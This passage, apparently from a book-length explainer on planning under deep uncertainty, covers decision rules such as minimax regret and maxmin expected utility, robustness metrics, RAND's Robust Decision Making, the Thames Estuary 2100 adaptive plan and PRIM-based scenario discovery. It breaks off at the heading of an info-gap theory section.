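Equal weighting violates column duplication, and minimax regret violates row adjunction. Maximin violates column linearity, as the grant example shows, and so does Hurwicz's rule. Threshold counting violates more of the conditions than any of these rules. With a threshold of 50, for example, it ranks a plan that scores 60 in every scenario equal to one that scores 100 in every scenario, which violates domination.

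Milnor's result is that no rule can satisfy all the conditions. The conflict takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose plan X scores 70 in one future and 10 in another, and plan Y scores 10 and 70. By symmetry they tie. Now split the second future in two, and add a plan Z:

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2a | Future 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Z | 70 | 70 | 10 |

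Column duplication keeps X and Y tied. Z has the same scores as Y in a different order, so Y and Z tie by symmetry, and row adjunction means both ties hold when all three plans are on the list. X and Z must then tie, although Z scores 60 more in future 2a and the same elsewhere. An extra 60 points in that future therefore makes no difference to the ranking. By column linearity and symmetry, the same is true of any other future, whatever the other scores are. Raising the scores one future at a time then shows that a plan scoring 70 everywhere ties with a plan scoring 10 everywhere, which contradicts domination.

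In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) ends his argument at the tie between X and Z. He replaces domination with the stronger condition that a plan must rank higher if it is at least as good in every future and better in one. This rules out the tie without column linearity. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule is sensitive to how planners divide up the futures, so critics can't fault equal weighting alone for this. He suggests treating two futures as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, though he expects this to produce an enormous number of futures. Schwarz objects that the suggestion may give terrible advice, because someone who has seen a thousand black ravens would have to bet that the next one isn't black, since there are more ways of not being black.

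Arrow and Hurwicz kept column duplication and accepted the tie. Under their conditions, the choice depends only on each plan's best and worst scores, which Denœux considers a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. But a badly built reservoir that scores 70 in the wet future and 10 in the other three has the same best and worst scores as the sound reservoir, so the rule ranks them equally. Discarding any plan that is never better and sometimes worse than another would remove the bad reservoir, but not if it scored 71 in the wet future. Hurwicz's rule would then prefer it to the sound one at any β above zero. That choice gives up 60 points in the moderate future and 50 in the dry one to gain a single point in the wet one, which is much harder to accept than sensitivity to splitting.

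Schwarz thinks the lack of a good rule explains why a rational agent will always have probabilities, if only vague ones. The theorem does not prove this, because some rules break only one of its conditions, and some of those violations are tolerable. But it does give a reason to doubt the assumption of complete ignorance. Symmetry makes sense only if the planners have no reason to think one future more likely than another, and hydrologists usually know more than that.

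### Rules for a set of probabilities

A credal set can represent such partial knowledge, as with the hydrologists' range of 5 to 25 percent for the very dry future. The best-known rule for this case is maxmin expected utility, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the axioms. The chooser finds each plan's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set C, min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s), and picks the plan with the highest minimum. With the hydrologists' range, the minimum is 50.5 for small works, 54.5 for the reservoir and 40 for desalination, so the chooser picks the reservoir. The rule reduces to expected utility if C contains a single distribution and to maximin if C contains every possible distribution.

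Gilboa and Schmeidler start from another of Ellsberg's examples. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. But someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back in the second urn has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler turn this hedging into an axiom, which says that a person who is indifferent between two plans must consider a random mixture of them at least as good as either. They also weaken the usual independence axiom, which says that mixing two plans with the same third plan never changes which is better. They require this only when the third plan has the same result in every future. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the person ranks plans as if by the lowest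 expected utility over some set of distributions. Like Savage's theorem, this one does not guarantee that the distributions fit the evidence.

Two other rules avoid this pessimism by leaving some plans unranked. Maximality rejects a plan only if some other plan has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps a plan only if its expected value is at least as high as that of every alternative under at least one distribution in the set. In the water example, both rules reject desalination and keep the other two plans.

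Elga's bets on rain show how the three rules can differ. Suppose the woman whose probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent may accept only one of the two bets. Bet A's lowest expected value is −$5 and Bet B's is −$7.50, while declining is worth $0, so maxmin expected utility requires her to decline both. Maximality allows her to decline, because each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in her range. E-admissibility does not, because at every probability in her range at least one of the bets has an expected value of $2.50 or more. That seems a good reason to accept one of them, though she still has no way to tell which is better.

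The rules also differ in how much computing they need. For n plans, Denœux counts n² − n comparisons for maximality, while E-admissibility requires solving an optimisation problem for each plan. He suggests shortening the list with maximality first, which removes no E-admissible plans because they are all maximal.

### How a robustness measure is built

Analysts who compare plans by computer simulation use many more measures than these. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) shows that most of them are defined by three choices: how to transform the scores, which futures to keep, and how to combine the remaining scores into one number.

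| Measure | Transformation | Futures kept | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | None | All | Mean |
| Maximin | None | Worst | None needed |
| Hurwicz | None | Best and worst | Weighted mean |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Largest regret | None needed |
| Undesirable deviations | Shortfall from the plan's own median | Worst half | Sum |
| Starr's domain criterion | Meets the threshold or not | All | Share that meet it |

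Each choice reflects a judgment about what matters. A measure that keeps only the worst future is very cautious, and one that uses the 90th percentile of regret is slightly less so. The choice of summary can also change what a measure assesses. Desalination looks ideal when judged by undesirable deviations, which total zero, compared with 60 for the reservoir and 140 for small works, but a plan that scored −50 in every future would also get zero. Measures that combine the mean with the variance have a related fault, because raising a plan's best score increases its variance and can lower its rating. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures on European energy policy, recommends reporting average performance and spread separately so that planners can see the trade-off. In tests on three water systems, McPhail and colleagues found that the summary step had the most influence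 on whether two measures ranked plans alike.

One suggestion is to match the performance measure to the decision. A pass-or-fail measure suits a city's water supply, which must not run out. Regret suits a utility that fears spending too much on capacity it will never need. The worse the consequences of failure, the more attention extreme futures deserve.

Starr's domain criterion extends threshold counting from a short list of futures to a continuous range. It measures the volume of the region of plausible futures where a plan meets the threshold, which analysts usually estimate by the share of simulated futures in which the plan passes. The size of a failure doesn't affect the result, so a score of −60 counts the same as a near miss. Info-gap robustness also uses a threshold, but it measures how far conditions can depart from one estimate before the plan fails to meet that threshold.

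The criterion also implicitly brings back equal weighting, because a share of futures counts each future equally. The share can therefore depend on how analysts sample the futures, even when the plan, the threshold and the limits of the range stay the same. Suppose the utility's reservoir copes as long as severe droughts come no more than once in 20 years on average, and the plausible range runs from once in 10 years to once in 100. If analysts spread their simulations evenly over the interval between droughts, the reservoir passes from 20 to 100 years, which is 89 percent of the range. If they spread them evenly over the annual chance of a drought, it passes from 1 to 5 percent, which is 44 percent of the range from 1 to 10 percent.

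## Robust Decision Making and plans that adapt

A rule such as minimax regret can only rank the plans it is given. If every plan fails in some future, planners may gain more by designing a better one than by arguing over which rule to use. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper, Bankes and their colleagues developed at RAND, is a procedure for designing better plans. Analysts use a computer model to find the futures in which a plan fails, and the people responsible for the plan use those failures to improve it.

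### The loop

Most quantitative planning starts with a forecast and then works out the best response to it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running this analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, often the one an agency already has, and search for the futures in which it fails. Their model has to work out correctly what would follow from a given set of assumptions, but it doesn't have to predict the future. Running the model thousands of times does not correct an error in its equations.

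One of their examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan in 2007.

People first frame the problem by drawing up four lists: the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the levers that the planners can pull, the relationships that connect both to results, and the measures for judging those results. Here the uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own recycling goals. The levers included storing water from wet years and helping customers use less. A simulation of the region's water system supplied the relationships, and the measures were the costs of supplying water and of any shortages.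 The agency also set a performance threshold, counting the plan as a failure if its total cost was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. No computer can check these judgments, and the results will not include an uncertainty that everyone left off the list.

The computer then simulates the plan in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. RAND used 200 futures, and the 2005 plan failed in about 120 of them. That count depends on the range people choose for each factor and how they sample it, so it does not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. Starr's domain criterion has the same weakness.

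Next, a statistical algorithm searches for what the failures have in common, a step RAND calls scenario discovery. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed if rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. This description was short enough for managers to discuss and decide whether such a future was worth guarding against.

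People then propose changes, and the computer tests them in the same futures. One proposal kept the plan's immediate actions but added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. This alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. More recycling and more storage from wet years cut them to 25. Making every near-term improvement on the list would have removed nearly all of them but been harder to carry out. The computer can display that trade-off, but people have to settle it, and the agency chose the version with 25 failures. It could have repeated the process to see what those 25 had in common. The five-yearly check helps only if the agency notices a growing gap and responds to it, as the model assumes it will.

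Planners can also use a computer for part of the search for new plans. In many-objective search, an evolutionary algorithm generates many plans, simulates them, and creates the next generation by altering and recombining the best. Planners don't have to decide beforehand how much cost matters compared with reliability or the health of a river. The algorithm discards a plan only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one, and people choose among the rest after seeing the trade-offs. With many measures, one plan rarely matches or beats another on all of them, so hundreds can remain. If the algorithm scores plans only in a best-estimate future, the remaining plans may do badly in other futures, and analysts have to test them over the ensemble afterwards. Scoring each plan by its robustness across the ensemble avoids this, but testing 1,000 plans in 200 futures takes 200,000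 simulations per generation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists the many-objective version among the parts of the method that still need development.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of the method to ask whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as taxing carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless there is some market failure, because a technology that people still reject under the right tax is not worth its cost. But early buyers may help others by showing how well a technology works and helping manufacturers lower its price. Nobody knew how large these benefits would be, and the interested parties had very different expectations.

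Their model is agent-based, which means that it simulates many individual energy users instead of one average user. Each user chooses among three kinds of technology: high-emission (such as coal), medium-emission (such as natural gas) and low-emission (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). User i picks the technology with the highest expected value of

performance^αᵢ × cost^(αᵢ − 1) − λᵢ × (variance of performance + variance of cost).

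Here αᵢ is the importance the user gives to performance relative to cost, and λᵢ is the user's aversion to risk. Both vary among users. Users learn how a technology performs by asking a random sample of others, and an answer is less reliable the more the two users differ. After N adoptions, the technology's price has fallen to N^−β times the price of the first unit, so a larger β means a faster fall. Higher energy costs and spending on subsidies slow economic growth in the model, and damage from accumulated carbon dioxide reduces output.

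The model has over 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain. Robalino and Lempert gave the uncertain parameters plausible ranges and used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations consistent with the evidence. The model had to reproduce the energy market of 1995 and the emissions and energy use of the time. New technologies also had to take at least 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market, a limit that still allowed faster change than had happened historically. The search found 1,611 acceptable combinations, each specifying a future. Although all of them passed the same tests, annual emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion tons of carbon to more than 30 billion.

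They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, each with rules for changing course. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5 percent a year, but drops back to its starting level if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy starts at 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently if the technology passes 50 percent of the market, or if the technology has not reached 20 percent after 15 years.

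Testing every policy in every possible future would have taken too long and given results too complicated to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used the 1,611 futures to find which factors most affected low-emission technology's chance of holding over 20 percent of the market in 2045. They chose four: how fast the technology's price falls with use, how much users learn from each other, how much their preferences differ, and how averse they are to risk. They then compared the policies over a regular grid of values for these four factors and for the severity of climate damage, keeping everything else at its average.

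Robalino and Lempert judged the policies by regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045. Because chance affects the results, for instance through whom each user happens to ask, they averaged the figures over repeated runs. They thus used ordinary probabilities for the randomness within a future, but at this stage assigned none to the futures themselves.

The tax alone did best in the "classical limit", where users are much alike, learn little from each other and have little effect on prices. When the differences between users and their effects on each other and on prices were larger, the combined policy did better. Differences between users matter because they produce a few enthusiasts whom a subsidy can persuade to buy early, which gives later buyers better information and lower prices. The combined policy also did better when users' risk aversion was very low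 or very high, while the tax alone was preferable in between. When users hardly minded risk, the subsidy cheaply sped up a change that was coming anyway. When they were very averse to it, a few bad early experiences could delay the technology for years, and the subsidy helped it past that stage. The subsidy alone was never a workable response to climate change.

The grid covered only some of the possible futures, so Robalino and Lempert searched roughly 5,000 more for counterexamples. In every new case they found where the tax alone did better, there was no learning, users had identical preferences and learned little, or energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other futures, the results varied so much by chance that they could not tell which policy was better.

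This is good evidence that they understood their model, but weaker evidence about energy policy. They concede that random sampling is "almost certainly a poor representation" of how people really learn about technologies. In an earlier version of the model, climate damage depended on each year's emissions rather than on the accumulated stock, and the combined policy did less well. A search through parameter values would not have found this difference, because the two versions use different equations.

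### The odds at which the choice changes

Neither the tax nor the combined policy was better in every future, so a government would still have to judge which kind of future was more likely. Robalino and Lempert asked what probabilities would make a government prefer one policy to the other, rather than assuming probabilities and working out which policy was best.

To compare the plans with and without the subsidy, suppose adding it gains G on average in futures where early adoption brings large benefits to others, and loses L on average where it does not. If p is the probability of large benefits, the expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when the odds, p/(1 − p), are greater than L/G. Robalino and Lempert put the break-even odds at about 1 to 2, so a government should add the subsidy if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the benefits are large. It can accept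 a lower chance if it expects serious climate damage.

A committee can use this result without agreeing on a probability. Members who put the probability at 40 percent and 90 percent should both vote for the subsidy, and only someone who puts it below the break-even point of one third has reason to object. A credal set that lies wholly on one side of that point also settles the decision.

The break-even figure depends on arbitrary weights, however. Robalino and Lempert ranked economies on a six-step scale from classical to least classical, and divided the probability of a non-classical world equally among the upper five steps. Someone who expected only mild departures from the classical case would probably require a higher probability of a non-classical world before adding the subsidy. The scale also raises all four factors together, so it leaves out futures in which, for example, prices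 fall quickly but users learn nothing from each other.

Lempert and colleagues describe a similar calculation that reached the US Congress in 2007, when it was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of simulations and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Members of Congress could doubt that a future Congress would pay nothing without having to predict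 what it would do. Congress renewed the guarantee, though the claim that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate is RAND's own.

### Signposts, triggers and pathways

The subsidy that ends at 50 percent market share and the water plan with a check every five years are both adaptive plans, which specify what to do now and how to decide what to do later. A signpost is a measure that planners monitor, such as market share, and a trigger is the value at which they act. These rules are part of the plan, so a computer can simulate them with the rest of it over the ensemble.

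Dynamic adaptive policy pathways extend the idea to a sequence of actions over several decades. For each action, planners identify the conditions under which it would no longer meet its performance threshold. A river wall, for instance, might be high enough for only half a metre of sea-level rise. Planners then identify which actions could come next and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one action to another. People who disagree about climate forecasts can still agree on much of this map, because the wall's limit is half a metre whether the sea reaches it in 2060 or 2110. The map also shows which early actions would rule out useful options later.

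The trigger has to come before the limit, because the sea will keep rising while engineers build the next defence. If the limit is 50 centimetres, building takes 15 years and the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 9 centimetres during construction, so the planners should act at 41 centimetres. At 12 millimetres a year, it will rise 18 centimetres, so they should act at 32. They therefore still need a forecast of sea level rise, but for 15 years instead of a century.

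### When waiting pays and when it fails

Suppose a utility can build a reservoir now for £100 million, or buy the site for £10 million and watch the climate for 15 years. If the climate turns dry, it will build the reservoir for the same £100 million and spend another £15 million on emergency supplies during construction. If it does nothing at all and the climate turns dry, shortages will cost £300 million. Ignoring interest, the total costs of these invented plans in millions of pounds are:

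| Plan | Climate stays wet | Climate turns dry |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 100 |
| Buy the site and watch | 10 | 125 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 300 |

Buying the site has a maximum regret of 25, compared with 100 for building now and 200 for doing nothing. It also has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a dry climate is between about 5 and 78 percent. Planners who minimize maximum regret would therefore buy the site, as would most planners who minimize expected cost. Flexibility is valuable under either approach, but planners will miss it if they compare only fixed plans.

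But the table assumes that the utility will recognise a dry climate in time. Suppose it uses severe droughts as its signpost, and the chance of one each year is 1 in 10 if the climate turns dry and 1 in 50 if it stays wet. If the trigger is two such droughts within the 15 years, the utility has only a 45 percent chance of reaching it in a dry climate. If the trigger isn't reached, the utility pays for both the site and the shortages, a total of £310 million. Lowering the trigger to one drought raises the chance of detecting a dry climate to 79 percent, but it also raises the chance of building an unnecessary reservoir in a wet climate from about 4 to 26 percent.

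Late or false signals make waiting less attractive. With the one-drought trigger, building now has the lower expected cost once the probability of a dry climate passes about 50 percent, instead of 78 percent. With the two-drought trigger, that threshold is about 41 percent. If the analysts add a future in which the climate turns dry but the utility never reaches its trigger, the minimax regret choice changes to building now, which has a largest regret of 100, compared with 210 for buying the site. Analysts who test an adaptive plan only in futures with clear signals will therefore overrate it. The utility could look for a better signpost, such as groundwater levels, which it can measure every month.

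Waiting is also dangerous when it allows an irreversible loss. A coastal utility that pumps its aquifer harder while it waits may draw in seawater and ruin the aquifer, and no action triggered later will restore it. But acting early can be irreversible too, since building a reservoir floods a valley. Planners should compare what each first step would rule out.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London has one of the best-known adaptive plans. Planners could not tell from climate models how high to build the river walls. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first Thames Estuary 2100 Plan in 2012, setting out several possible pathways and a framework for switching between them. The agency checks its signposts every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The signposts include the condition of the defences, the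 number of homes and the state of wildlife habitats. The agency uses the sea level to help decide when to raise walls and when to build a new barrier, as its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains.

The existing Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that can close off the river, has an unusually clear limit on how often it can close. Brand and Haigh, who worked on a tool for projecting its future use, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because engineers need the remaining time for maintenance. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) counts four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and over 100 since 2000. The barrier closed more than 50 times in the winter of 2013/14, which was the first time closures had exceeded the limit, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* (2014).

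That winter was weak evidence of rising seas, because 38 of the 43 closures by mid-February were responses to river flooding and only five to tidal flooding. A single winter is also a poor guide to the average. Yet planners who dismiss every bad winter as an exception could miss a change in the climate, just as the utility could by waiting for a second drought.

The Environment Agency has since brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that the agency's ten-year review allowed for up to 1.15 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under a higher scenario. The agency kept all its options for the barrier open.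 Raising the upstream defences will reduce London's reliance on the barrier, so the agency can prepare for higher water without yet choosing a replacement.

The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The agency had previously said the barrier could last until 2070, but its staff are having to close the gates more often than they expected, according to Greenwich Wire (2026). The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the cost of replacement at £20 billion or more.

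If the officials are right, a decision in 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years to design, approve, finance and build a replacement. The present barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood that prompted it, though construction took only the last 10 of those years. Hydrologist Hannah Cloke cites that delay in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* and would prefer a decision before 2040. Monitoring has given London decades of warning, but a decision in 2040 may still come too late.

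Acting on a warning also takes money and legal powers. UK Climate Risk reports that the plan's advisory group has asked the government for long-term funding and a statutory role for the plan in land-use decisions. Without this funding and authority, the agency could reach a trigger and be unable to build anything.

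## Scenario discovery: finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Planners can only choose a useful signpost if they know what would make their plan fail. Simulating the plan in 1,000 futures gives them this information, but as a table with 1,000 rows. Scenario discovery condenses the table into a short description of the conditions under which the plan fails, such as "rainfall drops by more than 10 percent and demand grows by more than 20 percent". A scenario here is a region that contains many futures. Analysts usually search for these regions with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm from *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999). *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied an early version of scenario discovery to water management in California.

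### Peeling away the successes

Suppose the utility simulates its reservoir in 1,000 futures that differ in rainfall, demand growth and interest rates. The planners set a performance threshold, and the computer labels each run 1 if the reservoir misses it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 200 runs fail.

PRIM starts with a box around all 1,000 runs, 20 percent of which are failures. It then tests the effect of cutting a thin slice, say 5 percent of the runs, from either end of each factor's range. With three factors, there are six possible cuts. Suppose the wettest 50 runs contain no failures and the 50 with the slowest growth in demand contain two. Cutting the wettest runs leaves 200 failures in 950 runs, or 21.1 percent, and cutting the slow-growth runs leaves 198, or 20.8 percent. If the driest 50 runs contain 35 failures, cutting them would lower the share to 17.4 percent. PRIM makes whichever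 cut leaves the highest share of failures, then repeats this on the smaller box.

The method is "patient" because the slices are thin. Shrinking the box to 170 runs takes about 35 cuts of 5 percent but only eight cuts of 20 percent, so a bad 20 percent cut would do much more damage. PRIM stops when the box contains too few runs to cut further. It keeps every box it made so that people can choose among them. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes an optional "pasting" step, which expands the box again for as long as the share of failures does not fall.

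Some of the cuts will reflect chance patterns in the sample. Suppose a box with limits on all three factors contains 170 runs, of which 143 are failures. Removing the limit on interest rates expands the box to 180 runs with 150 failures, and the share of failures falls only from 84.1 to 83.3 percent. If every run had an 83.3 percent chance of failing whatever the interest rate, 170 runs would include at least 143 failures more than 40 percent of the time. The limit adds almost nothing, so the analysts should drop it. This test is lenient toward limits, because PRIM tried many cuts and kept the ones that happened to look best.

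### Coverage, density and interpretability

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. The final box holds 150 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 75 percent. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. Of the 180 runs in this box, 150 fail, so its density is 83 percent. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the description, and analysts usually judge it by counting the restricted factors. This box restricts two, rainfall and demand.

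The plan also fails in 50 of the 820 runs outside the first box, about 6 percent. Analysts can apply PRIM again to those 820 runs to look for a second box, though each new box makes the description longer.

Improving one of the three measures usually makes another worse. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) gives an example using the cost to the United States of helping to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million. Analysts ran an economic model on all 384 combinations of assumptions about eight groups of technologies, and PRIM produced three boxes for the high-cost runs. The percentages below are Lempert's, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

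| Technologies that improve too little | Runs in box | High-cost runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 81% | 65% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 58% | 94% |

Lempert uses the middle box to argue that without progress in carbon capture and transport, the target could be unacceptably expensive whatever happens to the other technologies. The counts support a weaker conclusion. Inside that box, costs are high in 45 of the 48 runs where building technology lags, but in only 17 of the 48 where it improves. Better building technology is therefore a promising way to limit the cost, which the simpler description leaves out.

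The best box therefore depends on its purpose. An agency that wants an early warning needs high coverage, because a failure outside the box would take it by surprise. An agency deciding whether to pay for an expensive remedy may care more about density.

### Trees and newer methods

The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, usually built with an algorithm called CART. CART splits the runs in two with the yes-or-no question that best separates failures from successes, such as whether rainfall drops by more than 10 percent, and then splits each part again. The resulting regions do not overlap, and together they cover the whole space, including the parts where the plan is safe. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) notes that trees often beat PRIM on coverage and density, but can need so many regions that the description is no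 longer useful. According to Arzamasov, trees can also change a lot from one set of runs to another and include irrelevant factors, faults that PRIM shares to some extent.

PRIM maximises only density, while CART tries only to keep the results within each region as uniform as possible. In *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2018) argues that analysts want coverage, density and interpretability together, and treats them as separate objectives in one search. PRIM can also miss a better box because it always makes the cut that looks best at the time. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) address this in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* by running PRIM many times on random selections of runs and factors, and keeping the boxes that no other box beats on coverage and density together.

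Having few runs causes a different problem, because the failure rate observed in each slice is then imprecise. With 200 runs, the first slice of 5 percent contains 10 runs, and after 20 cuts a slice contains about four. If a slice holds n runs and has a true failure rate of μ, the observed rate has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. For a true rate of 20 percent and 10 runs, the typical error is about 13 percentage points, so PRIM can easily remove the wrong slice.

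Arzamasov reduces this error by first training a random forest, which averages many classification trees, on the available simulations to predict whether a run will fail. The forest then labels a large number of new futures with very little computation, and PRIM searches those instead. In tests on an electrical grid model and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. It works only if the forest's predictions are accurate enough, because PRIM will reproduce any systematic mistake in them.

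Torres Lahoz and colleagues propose using the results of earlier simulations to choose new ones. They fit a fast statistical approximation to the first runs, use PRIM to find a provisional box, then run the full simulation at new points inside the box or on its edges. They repeat this several times, so most of the computing is spent where the boundary is uncertain.

Neither approach changes the shape of the box. Suppose a plan fails whenever the percentage drop in rainfall and the percentage growth in demand add up to more than 30. The boundary is a slanted line, so a box, which limits each variable separately, has to leave out some failures or include some successes. Some algorithms make slanted cuts, but people find it harder to discuss a weighted sum of rainfall and demand than two separate limits. Slanted cuts don't always improve the results either. HHCART(D), a tree algorithm that makes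 them, did no better than PRIM and CART when researchers compared the three.

### The Inland Empire study

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in California shows how many choices people make before an algorithm draws a box. The team used climate projections that combined 21 global models. These suggested that by 2030 the region's summers would warm by 0.1 to 2°C, and that winter precipitation would more probably fall, by up to 20 percent, than rise, by about 10 percent. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) also lists uncertainties such as how much water new housing would use and what efficiency programmes would cost.

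The team simulated the agency's 2005 plan up to 2040 in 200 futures and added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages. It priced shortages at the cost of buying extra imported water during a drought, about 2.5 times the current price. The agency's threshold, 20 percent above the expected cost, was $3.75 billion. In one future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages $1.9 billion, but this total of $5.3 billion counts the same as a total of $3.76 billion because both exceed the threshold.

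The box for the nearly 120 failures combined lower precipitation, less rain reaching the aquifers and a larger loss of imports than expected. Knowing these conditions helped the agency judge possible remedies. For instance, storing water from wet years reduces shortages in a temporary drought, but RAND found that it does not help if precipitation declines permanently.

In an earlier round of the same project, the agency counted any future that led to a water shortage as a failure, whatever the cost. The resulting box again included precipitation and groundwater, but its third condition was that the recycling programme missed its goals, and imports were not part of it. Lempert reports that the team named this scenario "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling". If a manager saw only one of the two boxes, which one it was would determine whether they watched the recycling programme closely or worried about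 imports.

RAND's cost analysis covered only futures in which precipitation declines, so the 60 percent failure rate does not apply to the full range of climate projections. The website Uncertain Futures describes a second scenario from the project, in which rain is plentiful, recycling succeeds, and the plan builds more supply than the region needs.

Lempert and colleagues conclude that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three conditions in the cost box occur together. That follows only if the box has high coverage. Even at 75 percent coverage, 30 of the 120 failures would lie outside the box.

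The exact limits of the box are uncertain too. Torres Lahoz and colleagues use the kth root of n as a rule of thumb for how thoroughly n runs explore k factors. It is roughly the number of values per factor that the same runs could cover on a regular grid. For the Inland Empire's 200 runs and six factors it is 2.4, within the rule's minimum range of 1.5 to 3. Their own study reached 5.8 with 200 runs and three factors. Exploring six factors that thoroughly would take 40,000 runs. A limit such as the 3 percent drop in groundwater is therefore probably less precise than it looks.

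### Why density is not a probability

A box's density depends on how the analysts sampled the futures, so a density of 83 percent does not mean that the plan has an 83 percent chance of failing if the future falls inside the box. Suppose the drier half of the worked example's box has 88 failures in 90 runs and the wetter half has 62 in 90. Sampling the drier half three times as heavily would have raised the density to 91 percent, while sampling the wetter half three times as heavily would have lowered it to 76 percent. The share of runs that fall inside the box, 180 of 1,000, also depends on the sampling, so it does not mean that the future has an 18 percent chance of falling there.

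People are likely to read probabilities into a set of scenarios even when none are given. Lempert cites evidence that when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a well-known set of emissions scenarios without probabilities, many users supplied their own by counting the scenarios or treating them as equally likely.

The Inland Empire team brought in probabilities only after it had found the box. In the first round, it calculated that the agency should invest in extra water efficiency immediately if the dry scenario was more than 25 percent likely. Climate models and the judgments of staff and local stakeholders gave a best estimate of 30 percent, so a small error in that estimate could reverse the decision. Lempert concludes that none of the fixed plans looked robust, and the team went on to develop plans that could adapt. The agency still had to think about probability,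 but scenario discovery reduced the question to the chance of one clearly described scenario.

A box also describes a model, which may be wrong about the world. Torres Lahoz and colleagues looked for conditions in which planting more greenery along streets in Copenhagen would fail to reduce stress. Their stress model was based on 20 volunteers' ratings of videos of streets in Lisbon, and it explained 53 percent of the variation in those ratings. Running the model more times could not show whether people walking in Copenhagen react as the volunteers did. The Inland Empire model has a similar weakness. It assumes that the agency can always buy enough water to cover a shortage, but a drought across all of California might leave nobody with water to sell.

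Planners often leave out the events that would surprise them most. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies, which found that none of the studies using simulation models had considered surprises. Uncertain Futures notes that an earthquake or a court ruling could interrupt the Inland Empire's supply of imported water. Scenario discovery will not include such an interruption in any box if analysts leave it out of the simulation.

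## Info-gap theory: how wrong can the estimate be before a plan fails?

Info-gap theory measures how far reality can depart from the planners' best estimate before a plan stops being good enough. It starts from that single estimate, whereas scenario discovery searches a range of futures for a plan's failures. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory from his work on mechanical reliability. He intended it for the common situation in which planners have an estimate, such as a hydrologist's figure for a river's future flow, but nobody can say how wrong it might be. Ben-Haim reports that researchers have since used the theory in fields from engineering design and conservation to finance and homeland security.

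### Robustness and opportuneness

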